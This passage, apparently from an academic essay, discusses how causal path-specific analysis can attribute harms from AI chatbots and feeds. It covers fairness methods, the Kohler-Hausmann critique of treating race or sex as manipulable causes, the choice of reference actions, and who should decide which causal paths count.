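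The two rulings therefore let lawsuits continue without deciding whether a user's own act broke the chain of causation. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that the negligence and wrongful death claims will depend on causation and the facts of each case. Settlements can postpone a ruling on that question, and AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* says causation must be judged case by case because many factors influence suicides.

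### Permissible paths from race or sex

Algorithmic fairness researchers have argued about how to choose paths for longer than researchers who study AI and human responses. For example, a university might have two departments that each treat men and women alike, one admitting 60% of applicants and the other 20%. If 70% of men and 30% of women apply to the first department, the university admits 48% of men and 32% of women. The direct effect of sex on admission is zero, and the whole 16-point gap runs through the choice of department. Either all of the gap counts as discrimination or none of it does, depending on whether that path is considered permissible.

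Several methods require the analyst to specify which causal paths are fair. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus et al., 2017) lets the analyst name "resolving" variables, which sex or race may influence in ways the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. A path from sex or race to the decision that passes through no resolving variable is a sign of discrimination. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2018) defines discrimination as an effect along forbidden paths and fits a predictive model that keeps this effect within a set limit. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa, 2019) corrects the variables on unfair paths and keeps the information that reached them in fair ways.

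The analyst cannot use any of these methods to determine whether choosing a department is a fair path. More data could help, for example by showing that teachers steer girls away from certain subjects. But people who agree that this happens can still disagree about whether the university should make up for it.

Kohler-Hausmann and Hu object to an earlier step, which is treating race or sex as a cause that can be varied on its own. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), Kohler-Hausmann argues that race is not a treatment that a researcher can change while holding everything else about a person fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?*, extend the argument to causal graphs. If being a woman in a given society partly consists in facing certain expectations about what to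 study, those expectations are not a later effect of sex, and no intervention could change sex without changing them. Someone who draws an arrow from sex to department choice has therefore made an assumption about what sex is before labeling any path as fair or unfair.

A common reply is to vary something narrower. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent employers invented résumés and found that those with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The researchers could easily change the name without changing anything else. But the result is evidence of racial discrimination only because people already understand what the names signify and think employers should ignore it.

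The objection is weaker for an AI's actions than for race or sex. An exchange can remove a sell order, and a court can withhold a printout of risk scores, without changing what the order or the printout is. The objection is stronger for conversations than for these actions. A chatbot's tenth reply depends on the user's earlier messages, which depend on the chatbot's earlier replies. A graph with one variable for "what the chatbot wrote" and another for "how the user responded" may divide something that the two produced together. Goldman makes a similar complaint about separating an app's design from its content.

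### Do total effects avoid the problem?

Investigators who report only total effects, without dividing them by path, still have to make judgments. The total effect of the personalized feed was 10 or 25 minutes, depending on the reference action. Investigators must also choose an outcome and an end date, since a feed that adds 10 minutes a day this week might bore people by next year. Everyday claims such as "the clinician is to blame" also rely on a comparison, which the speaker seldom states. If investigators provide a graph and name the reference action, an opponent can point to a missing arrow or an odd comparison and redo the calculation.

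This is a good reply to anyone who prefers unstated intuitions, but path-specific results need more choices than totals do, and each choice is another chance to favor one side. The choices are visible only to people who see the graph and can read it. A hospital board could easily see the 45.6% that Triantafyllou and colleagues attribute to later decisions without seeing the reference action, noise model or order of switching behind it. People who object to the variables themselves can't express that objection by moving an arrow, so the graph doesn't help them.

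### Reporting the choices or handing them over

Analysts can report results under several graphs and reference actions and check which conclusions hold under all of them. In the feed example, the natural direct effect is larger than the natural indirect effect under both references, though only narrowly with the popularity list. It is therefore safer to claim that content mattered more than extra visits than to claim any specific percentage. Two ways of drawing the human response, three reference actions and two ways of treating trust would produce 12 sets of results, and a company could publish the most flattering one. A regulator can reduce that risk by requiring the company to name its graph and reference action before it collects data.

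Sensitivity analysis is useful for an unknown quantity that has a true value, such as the strength of a hidden cause that affects both trust and purchases. Analysts can vary the assumed strength and report a range. But they choose the reference action, so it has no true value to estimate. Averaging the feed's effects of 10 and 25 minutes gives 17.5 minutes, which isn't the effect of replacing the feed with either alternative. Analysts should report such results separately and state which reference action each one uses.

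Designers could also ask the people affected. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed people about which facts a program should use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Respondents often disagreed, but much of the disagreement came from different beliefs about the facts, such as whether a person can control them. Respondents used those beliefs to judge fairness in similar ways. This suggests that evidence could settle some disputes about paths. Asking a feed's heaviest users which reference action is fair would be harder, because the feed may have shaped what they consider normal. The same problem arises when designers ask users which of their preferences to treat as delicate.

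Legislatures and courts have the authority to make these choices and already make many of them. A statute can specify the reference action, a standard of care can set how much checking a clinician owes a patient, and a jury can decide whether a person's act was foreseeable. But the answers can vary by jurisdiction and legal claim, and lawyers choose claims partly based on which paths those claims allow. For example, a family suing over a chatbot has good reason to blame a missing age check instead of the chatbot's words if it expects a free-speech defense.
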